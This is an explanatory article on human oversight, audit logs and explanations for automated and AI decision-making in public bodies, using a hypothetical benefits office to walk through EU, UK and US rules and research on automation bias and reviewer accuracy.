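# Human review, audit trails and explanations for AI in high-stakes public decisions

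## How automated systems enter public decisions

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or help officials make, decisions about individual people, such as whether someone receives a benefit or a visa, whether a court grants bail, or which treatment a health service pays for. Some systems apply rules that officials wrote in advance. Others compute a score from patterns in past cases, and newer ones write text. Public bodies usually promise that a person checks the result before it takes effect. Lawmakers have added further safeguards, chiefly records, explanations and audits. Each serves a different purpose at a different point in the procedure.

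### One claim, from data to letter

A hypothetical benefits office uses a model to score each claim from 0 to 100. A higher score means the claim more closely resembles past claims that the office later found it should not have paid. If a claim scores 50 or above, the model recommends suspending payment, and a caseworker confirms or overrides the recommendation. The model makes 10,000 of these recommendations a year, about 40 every working day. If 1% of them are wrong, 100 people could lose money the office owes them.

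The process begins overnight, well before a caseworker opens the file, when the system collects a claimant's declared income and the tax authority's record of her wages. The two differ for April because her employer paid part of her March wages late. The first log entry should be made at this point and list which records the system fetched, from where and when. The model then turns the data into a score, say 63, and a second entry should hold the inputs, the score, the model version and the threshold in force that day. The caseworker sees a recommendation to suspend, with an explanation written for him that points to the gap between the two income figures.

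This is the human checkpoint, where a person must accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. The caseworker can check the payslips or telephone the claimant, and may find that the gap is a matter of timing. A third log entry records what he saw, what he decided and why. If he accepts the output, the office stops the payment and sends the claimant a letter. The letter contains another explanation, written for her, of what the office decided, on which facts and under which rule, and of how she can appeal. An auditor works outside this process. She examines the model and its threshold before the office switches it on, and later reviews thousands of files together.

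Only the checkpoint can stop a wrong suspension before the rent is due. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, likewise argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight matters most while a system is running, because a person can still step in before the output has any effect. The log entries together form an audit trail, the linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision. The trail can't prevent a wrong decision on the day, but a year later it may be the only way to establish what the caseworker saw, or whether the model that ran in April was the one the office had tested in January. The letter reaches the one person who knows about the late wages. The auditor can find patterns that no single file shows, such as the model scoring everyone with irregular pay too high. She can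 also sample claims that scored below 50, which caseworkers in this procedure never see.

### Rules, scores and generated text

A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote, such as stopping a payment if monthly income exceeds the limit. The same facts always give the same result, and the office can quote the rule in its decision letter as the reason. If a rule is faulty, the system tends to fail for everyone the rule covers.

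The office's model, by contrast, gets the weight of each factor from a fitting procedure that its developers ran on past claims with known outcomes. No official decided that a recent change of address should add eleven points. The score of 63 reflects the claim's resemblance to earlier claims and establishes nothing about this claimant. It can be read as a 63 per cent chance of overpayment only if somebody has checked the scores against later outcomes. Managers chose the cut-off of 50. If they lower it, the office will suspend more valid claims, and if they raise it, the office will pay more invalid ones.

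A generative model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text from patterns in very large collections of writing. The office might use one to summarise a long file for the caseworker or to draft the letter. The model can describe the same file differently on two occasions, and it can fluently state a fact that the file does not contain. It also has no score to inspect or threshold to adjust. A single claim may well involve all of these systems, with the caseworker seeing a generated summary beside the score and a fixed rule calculating the amount.

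In the EU the difference matters legally. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) stress that the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. The core of that definition is that the system infers from its input how to generate an output. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) that, under Recital 12 of the Act, the definition should leave out systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning organisation, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, falls inside the definition when an authority uses it to judge eligibility for benefits.

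On that reading, the Act covers the office's fitted model. It would probably not cover a points table that a committee of officials had drawn up by hand, even if the scale, cut-off and final letter were the same and left the claimant in an identical position. The line between AI and hand-written rules is also unclear, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, names expert and knowledge-based systems among the types of AI that testing bodies may assess. For human oversight, the EDPS counts automated decision-making with or without AI. That seems the sounder approach for claimants, since a wrong rule can stop a payment just as a wrong score can.

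### Decision support and solely automated decisions

The office would call its model decision support, meaning that its output advises a person who formally takes the decision. A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, even if someone signs it. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect, although courts and regulators have their own tests. The same software can therefore be decision support when a caseworker checks the payslips, and solely automated when the caseworker confirms forty suspensions in a morning without opening anything.

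The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this second situation. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the process is automated and apply matching oversight. Researchers have tried to measure this. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of state and county systems, uses a scale on which 2 means that the system supports a human decision-maker from the input stage, 1 that a person comes in after the algorithm's decision, and 0 that oversight is absent or nominal. Whether oversight is nominal depends on how often reviewers are on record as rejecting recommendations. The benefits office's organisation chart would suggest a score of 2, but its logs might show so few rejections that it scores 0. The measure is rough, because reviewers of a very accurate model would also have little to reject.

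A public description of an automated system seldom shows how much the system influences decisions in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a tool for assessing benefits eligibility, in a public register of algorithms. According to the entry, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may feel compelled to accept output that they and their managers regard as neutral, and an eligible person may then go without benefits. The paper presents this harm as a hypothetical scenario and gives no count of wrongful denials by Avola's users.

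### Why public decisions differ from commercial ones

Companies also score people, but an applicant rejected by one bank can try another, and a bank that rejects a sound borrower loses the interest she would have paid. The benefits office has no competitor to which she could take her claim, and it can compel her to provide documents, reclaim past payments and impose penalties. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* records whether the state or the recipient bears the burden of false alarms in each system, and lists suspension, recovery of payments and penalties among the burdens that can fall on recipients. In the invented office, a mistaken suspension saves public money until someone notices it, so the mistake does not show up in the budget as a loss.

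Officials must also give reasons for their decisions. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights places that duty on the Union's own administration, and national administrative law commonly places a similar one on national offices. "Your score was 63" would be a poor reason, because a statute may allow suspension when a claimant had undeclared income but not normally when she only resembles people who had. In the benefits office, the caseworker has to get from the score to a fact about the claimant and a condition in the law.

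### Which public uses are high-risk

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring, places its heaviest obligations on high-risk systems, requires disclosure from systems such as chatbots, and treats most other AI as minimal risk, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs a third-party safety assessment, or because its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of stand-alone uses in eight areas. Most public decisions fall under Annex III, which covers benefits, the triage of emergency calls, several police uses (including assessing the risk of reoffending and the reliability of evidence), the examination of visa and asylum applications, and tools that assist judges. For benefits, the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's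 *AI Act Documents* covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, such as contractors, use to evaluate eligibility and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" support.

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot alter. In the Commission's examples, a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk. So is one that flags applications for possible fraud, even though a person then takes over. A flag alone can lead to delay or suspension.

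Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption excludes any system that profiles people, which a model scoring claimants from their personal data almost certainly does. Text tools qualify more easily. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler, provided that he reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding, but not a chatbot that answers his legal questions about a particular claim. The treatment of summaries is open to question, because human involvement cannot take a system off the list, yet this exemption depends on a busy official checking the original reports when the summary was meant to save him from reading them.

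### Who must do what

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. For the benefits office, the main duties are as follows.

| Matter | Provider (the software company) | Deployer (the benefits office) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Builds in automatic recording of events (Article 12) | Keeps the logs under its control, normally for at least six months (Article 26) |
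| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand, disregard and stop it (Article 14) | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it (Article 26) |
| Information | Writes instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits (Article 13) | Follows the instructions and tells affected people that it uses the system (Article 26) |
| Assessment before use | Manages risks and shows conformity with the Act (Articles 9 and 43) | Assesses the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) |

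An office that builds its own model has the provider's duties as well as those of an office using the system. An office that buys a model can take on the provider's duties later. Under the Commission's draft, this happens if the office puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims would be an example of the last. This division of duties has an obvious weak point when a caseworker reviews the system's output, because the company controls what the screen shows and the office controls how long the caseworker has to look at it.

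The 2026 amendment to the European Union's regulation also relaxed a general duty on staff knowledge. The new Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support the development of "AI literacy" among their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A separate rule still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

### When the duties begin

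The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The legislators' main reasons were delays with technical standards and national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and the regulation doesn't tie them to the standards.

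Systems that public authorities already use have a date of their own. In general the high-risk duties do not reach a system that was on the market or in service before they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Article 111(2) makes an exception for high-risk systems intended for public authorities: their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline stood in the original Act, as the Commission's draft confirms, and the amendment left it alone. (Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems have until 31 December 2030.)

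The cut-off for counting as an existing system has moved from 2 August 2026 to the new starting dates. It applies by type and model, so if a company lawfully supplied one office before the cut-off, later copies of the unchanged design share the grace period. If the benefits office switches its model on in November 2027 and does not change the design, the high-risk duties will not apply to it until August 2030. An office that launches a new design a month later must comply from the first day. During the extra 32 months or so, the benefits office's model would make about 27,000 recommendations to suspend, and claimants would have to rely on data-protection and administrative law.

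## When human involvement counts in law

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, the benefits office's claimants rely largely on data-protection law, and much of their protection depends on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. The central EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for someone or affect that person in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Only the last exception is of much use to a benefits office. Stopping a payment has a legal effect, so without an authorising law the office has to show that its caseworkers take a meaningful part in the decision.

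### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. Since the bank grants or refuses the loan, the agency could otherwise argue that it only helps to prepare the bank's decision. The Court wanted to close a gap that would leave a borrower able to learn little about her score, because the bank did not know how it was calculated and the agency would not owe her an explanation if it had taken no decision. Teun Struycken, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025) that Article 22 therefore applies when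 the outcome depends mainly on a computer-generated probability, even if a human takes the final decision.

The Court set no percentage above which reliance becomes strong, and a confirmation rate alone would not show how strongly the benefits office relies on the model. Suppose caseworkers confirm 9,900 of the model's 10,000 recommendations. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, a team that checked every payslip and made no mistakes would confirm the same number as a team that rejected a hundred at random without opening a file. The difference is the basis for each decision. A caseworker who finds undeclared income in the payslips has his own reason to suspend, and the score only prompted him to look. If he sees only a score of 63, the score has in effect decided the case, and on the reasoning in *SCHUFA* his signature doesn't change that. A contractor that calculated the scores for the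 office could then be in the same position as the credit agency.

### Selecting people for a check

Many systems first choose which cases an official should look at. The Dutch tax office runs selection rules over every income tax return, sends some returns to staff and turns the rest into assessments automatically. In 2024 the government asked the national data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether Article 22 covers this selection. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) concludes that selection is a decision, because the term includes any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The rules also profile the taxpayers they do not select, by giving them a low-risk profile.

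The authority nevertheless considers selection for a check lawful in most cases, because the consequences are too slight for Article 22 to apply. Answering a few questions, waiting longer for an assessment, or being more likely to have a real mistake discovered does not affect someone significantly. The authority considered heavier consequences significant, such as an unannounced home visit made solely because of the automated selection, or a risk label that one public body automatically shares with others. Repeated checks can also be significant, for instance if selection in one year leads to a full check every year afterwards.

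Suppose the benefits office stopped recommending suspensions and just sent every claim that scored 50 or more to a caseworker. On the authority's reasoning, the office could probably do this without a special law, as long as payments continued until a caseworker had reviewed the claim. It would have to look for discrimination beforehand and periodically afterwards, and eventually tell claimants why it had selected them. If it withheld payment until the review, the selection alone would cut off a claimant's income, and the office could hardly call that an ordinary check.

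The authority said that the official doing the check must know how the selection rule works and how it shapes the final decision, and must find out whether the assumption behind the rule holds in the case at hand. If the tax office selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, an official must check whether this homeowner made one. An official who does not know how the rule works provides no meaningful involvement, and the decision remains solely automated. This condition is fairly easy to meet with a rule about homeowners, but much harder with the benefits office's fitted model, in which a recent change of address adds eleven points and no caseworker could explain why. The authority would not allow any selection based on criteria that nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because the person selected could not effectively challenge them in court.

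A member of the Dutch parliament asked whether the authority was applying Article 22 less strictly than the Court. Struycken replied that it was not, since both the authority and the Court require meaningful human involvement. The answer is persuasive for tax returns, because when the rules do not flag a return, the tax office bases the assessment on the figures in the return and on facts it already holds. The taxpayer's risk profile does not affect the amount, which matters because Dutch law lets public bodies take automated decisions only if they are not based on profiling. The benefits office, by contrast, uses the score as a ground for stopping a payment, which brings it much closer to *SCHUFA*.

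### The United Kingdom's five criteria

On 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom replaced the Article 22 it had inherited with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which allow most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, describes this as a move away from a model based on prohibition. The safeguards must allow the affected person to learn about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The law is stricter about sensitive information. An office that scored disability claims from health data would need either the claimants' explicit consent or both a law that required or authorised the decision and a recognised ground of substantial public interest.

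Under Article 22A a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March 2026, sets out five criteria for the person involved, who should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
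- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The person should meet these criteria in every case, before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how they were involved. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the benefits office suspended payments automatically while managers reviewed one recommendation in twenty, at least 9,500 suspensions a year would be solely automated.

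The ICO does not expect the reviewer to repeat the machine's work. In its example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. A caseworker who reads the two sets of income figures and considers why they differ seems to be in a similar position. The ICO adds that profiling needs more care, because a reviewer may be unable to explain or challenge a complex profile, and a score of 63 is harder to review than a list of late arrivals.

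The ICO's draft differs from the Dutch position on fixed rules. If a person sets a simple rule in advance and software applies it, the ICO considers that the person took the decision. Its example is a business that accepts only certain payment cards. A benefits office might argue the same about a rule that stops payments to anyone whose income is above a limit. The draft does not clearly define how simple the rule must be, and the argument looks weak if the software must first combine several records to work out someone's income. In the Netherlands, the automatic stop would be a decision under Article 22 in either case, because it has a legal effect.

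Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set parallel rules for police forces and other law-enforcement bodies. These rules cover only adverse effects, and they let a force set aside the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if someone meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out token review, or to approve an arrangement that would fail the ICO's criteria.

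The five criteria are provisional. The ICO's (2026) consultation on the draft closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator planned to issue final guidance in the summer and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, would not take effect until 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the final guidance has appeared or whether the ICO has changed the criteria.

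### The AI Act's division of labour

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, they will cover the benefits office's model whether or not a caseworker is involved. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

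For the benefits office, the software company might display the income records beside the score and make overriding a recommendation as easy as accepting it. The company can build such measures into the product or identify others for the office to carry out. Under Article 26, the office must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the "necessary support". The office remains free to organise its own staff. The Act sets no minimum time for a case, and Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Whether thirty seconds a case would be enough therefore depends on how courts and authorities interpret "necessary support".

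The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity. EU or national legislators can also lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate. Public bodies in these areas are the most likely to use the technology, so national exemptions could mean that the two-person rule rarely applies.

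Technical standards should eventually make Article 14 more concrete. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, presents prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight dated September 2026. The draft contains terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, and is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These include the software company, and the benefits office if it builds its own model, but the draft applies less directly to an office that buys one. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can benefit from a legal presumption that its system complies. Following prEN 18229-3 does not yet give a provider that presumption, because the standard is still a draft, as the "pr" in its number indicates.

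### What regulators expect of the organisation

A qualified reviewer can still lack time, information or a manager's backing, so recent guidance also covers the organisation around the reviewer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on an earlier conclusion that the few existing court rulings give little help in defining "meaningful". The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, and it applies to every sector, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The guidance offers examples and questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government news page.

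Under the first heading, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This helps the claimant whose wages were late, because the model has no information about her employer's payroll. For the benefits office, technology and design would include what the caseworker's screen shows, and process would include whether he sees the file before the payment stops. Governance would cover who is responsible if a manager's targets leave no time for phone calls. According to Privacy-Web's *Betere besluitvorming met AI*, the guidance is meant to help organisations arrange human involvement that keeps a decision outside Article 22. A review that begins only after the claimant objects comes too late to do this.

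In September 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together data-protection authorities from around the world, adopted a broader text, the *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution lists six considerations: the reviewer's independence (including freedom from reprisals), clarity of role, expertise and resources, the timing of the review, and how the organisation evaluates the reviewer. Under the resolution, organisations should judge reviewers by their diligence, not the outcome of the decision, which would rule out rewarding caseworkers for the number of payments they stop.

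The Global Privacy Assembly also suggests that organisations test reviewers with "secret shopping", by feeding them incorrect decisions to see whether they notice. Such seeded cases would distinguish the two imaginary teams that each confirm 9,900 recommendations. The resolution accepts that a system may produce decisions too quickly, or in too great a number, for anyone to review each one, and proposes analysing samples instead. This is compatible with the ICO's position on spot checks, because sampling can reveal that a model has begun to fail even though every decision outside the sample remains solely automated.

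In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for the federal government, issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. It classed AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects, for example on civil rights or access to government services. This applied whether or not a person oversaw the decision. Agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. They also had to ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and had to stop using systems that did not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers. The memorandum did not list what a reviewer must do in each case, and it did not bind the state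 and county offices that run much of American welfare.

### The token reviewer

A law that regulates only solely automated decisions can reward an office for pretending to review its system's recommendations. If a caseworker needs twenty minutes to check a claim properly, 10,000 recommendations take about 3,300 hours a year. At one minute each, they take fewer than 170. The shorter check would save the benefits office roughly two full-time posts, and the office could still tell the public that a person takes every decision. If nobody looked further, it would also escape Article 22 in the EU, or the safeguards for automated decisions in the United Kingdom.

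The table shows how the rules treat three versions of the office, supposing in the last row that it were a US federal agency.

| Rule | Caseworker checks the payslips, then suspends | Caseworker confirms forty suspensions without opening a file | System suspends; a manager samples one case in twenty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and *SCHUFA* | Not solely automated | Solely automated; needs a law that authorises it | Solely automated; needs a law that authorises it |
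| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft criteria | Not solely automated if he meets all five | Solely automated; safeguards required | Solely automated; safeguards required |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk | High-risk; doubtful whether the office supports its overseers | High-risk; a competent person must still oversee the system |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact if the score is still a principal basis | High-impact | High-impact |

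Regulators respond to the objection that a token reviewer does not count as human involvement. The ICO asks for an active role in every decision, and the Dutch authority does not count an official who does not know how the selection rule works. In principle this answers the objection, because the office that saves 3,000 hours remains subject to the rules it hoped to avoid.

In practice, however, the office classifies its own procedure, and the claimant sees only a letter. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many of the employers had described their tools as decision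 support. The finding is hard to reconcile with the ICO's own impact assessment, published the same month. The ICO notes there that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, and infers from this that people remain involved and that true automated decision-making is rare. It also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs. If employers misjudge their own recruitment tools, neither the label nor the survey answer is good evidence of meaningful review.

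Penalties can be large, but they can come years after the events. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October 2026) reports that Uber was fined for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews. The drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. Because the Dutch authority treated the deactivations as fully automated, the fine gives little guidance on how much a reviewer must do for human involvement to count.

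Duties can instead attach to a system's influence or purpose, whoever signs the decision, as they do under M-25-21 and the AI Act. Australia has taken a similar approach to transparency. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use a computer program to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people, if the program is substantially and directly related to the decision. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), a law firm's account of the regulator's guidance, explains that this can cover a program that is a key factor in a human decision. The benefits office could not avoid such a duty by adding a token caseworker. The duty is much lighter than Article 22, though, because the office could keep confirming forty suspensions in a morning as long as its privacy policy mentioned the program.

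## Whether reviewers catch errors, and how to measure it

A caseworker can meet every legal criterion for meaningful involvement and still wrongly suspend the claimant whose employer paid her late. His review makes decisions more accurate only if the wrong recommendations he corrects outnumber the correct ones he overturns, and he can easily overturn more than he corrects.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

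Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Staff at the benefits office would make this error if they ignored a tip-off about a claim because the claim scored only 48. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice that other evidence contradicts. A caseworker would do this if he confirmed a suspension even though the payslip open in front of him showed it was unjustified.

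Experts are susceptible too, and the bias can persist after reviewers have been trained and told to verify the output. Automating part of a job can also weaken the skills needed for the rest of it. A caseworker who has spent two years confirming a model's scores may be worse at reading a payslip than he was before.

In the research that Green reviews, people rely on inaccurate recommendations and also discount accurate ones. The office therefore gains little by telling its caseworkers to be more sceptical in general, because they may then change more recommendations of both kinds. Caseworkers need to be able to tell accurate recommendations from inaccurate ones.

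Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of its source. This pattern did not appear in a later repetition with Dutch civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more careful. The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, but an office has reason to check for it, because it would not show up in an average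 over all claimants.

### People and algorithms in experiments

Green and Chen ran experiments in which people made predictions with the help of algorithmic risk scores. Green reports that the advice made people's predictions more accurate, but that they typically misjudged when to depart from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. In later simulated bail decisions, a risk score led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without their noticing. A caseworker who sees a score of 63 might likewise think harder about overpayment than about what a suspension would do to the claimant.

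*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

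The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
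|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice. People who judge hotel reviews little better than chance have no basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. A caseworker who has only the data that went into the score is probably in a similar position. If he telephones the claimant and learns about the late wages, he has evidence that the model didn't have.

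The averages need some caution because results varied greatly between experiments, participants ranged from doctors to students and online crowdworkers, and the tasks may not resemble officials' work. Still, a caseworker who confirms or overrides a suspension is choosing between fixed options, and the pooled result for tasks of that type was negative (g = −0.27). For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the pooled result was positive (g = 0.19) but not distinguishable from zero. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

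A more recent experiment, run in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied decisions by 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, according to the EDPS. Some received AI recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. They found that the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. The professionals also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were stated or implicit. Staff at a benefits office that praises them for stopping payments might likewise put that goal ahead of fairness.

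### When a review adds more errors than it removes

Three rates are enough to work out whether a review reduces errors. Let p be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong. Let h be the catch rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and f the rate of false overrides, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers change to wrong ones. Reviewers then remove errors equal to h·p of all recommendations and add errors equal to f·(1 − p). The number of errors falls only if

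h·p > f·(1 − p).

Suppose that 4% of the benefits office's 10,000 recommendations to suspend are wrong, instead of the 1% assumed so far. Its caseworkers catch 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly override 2% of the correct ones. They correct 120 of the 400 errors but cancel 192 of the 9,600 justified suspensions. Review therefore raises the number of errors from 400 to 472, even though the false-override rate is only 2%.

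The review fails to reduce errors because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. Reviewers must be more than 24 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a correct one before the total number of errors falls, and these caseworkers are only 15 times as likely. If 1% of recommendations were wrong, the ratio would have to exceed 99. At the caseworkers' ratio of 15, review reduces errors only when more than 6.25% of recommendations are wrong.

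At an error rate of 20%, the same caseworkers correct 600 errors and add 160, which reduces the total from 2,000 to 1,560. Review of constant quality therefore helps most when the model is least accurate. But the remaining errors are still nearly four times as many as the better model makes without review.

The inequality also helps interpret the experiments. In the hotel-review task, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and people using it were wrong 31% of the time, so they must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In the bird task, errors fell from 27% to 10%, so participants must have caught at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. If reviewers cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, h equals f, and their changes reduce errors only when more than half of the recommendations are wrong.

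The count so far weights all errors equally. The 120 corrections spare people with valid claims a suspension, while the 192 false overrides let invalid payments continue. If a wrongful suspension counts more than 1.6 times as much as an undue payment (192 divided by 120), the review still does more good than harm. Many people would set the figure well above 1.6, since a claimant can fall behind with her rent within weeks and the office can try to reclaim money later. An office that takes this view should also reconsider its cut-off of 50, since raising it would also prevent wrongful suspensions while letting more invalid payments continue, but would take no caseworker time.

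In practice the three rates influence one another. The EDPS points out that operators become less vigilant when failures are rare, so a better model may lower the catch rate of the people who check it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the reviewer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. Even an attentive reviewer cannot find late wages in a file that contains no payslips. Also, h does not cover claims that scored below 50.

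### Green's case for institutional oversight

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that review works. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 enacted or proposed laws. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise the deciding official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches share a weakness, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the checks these policies rely on.

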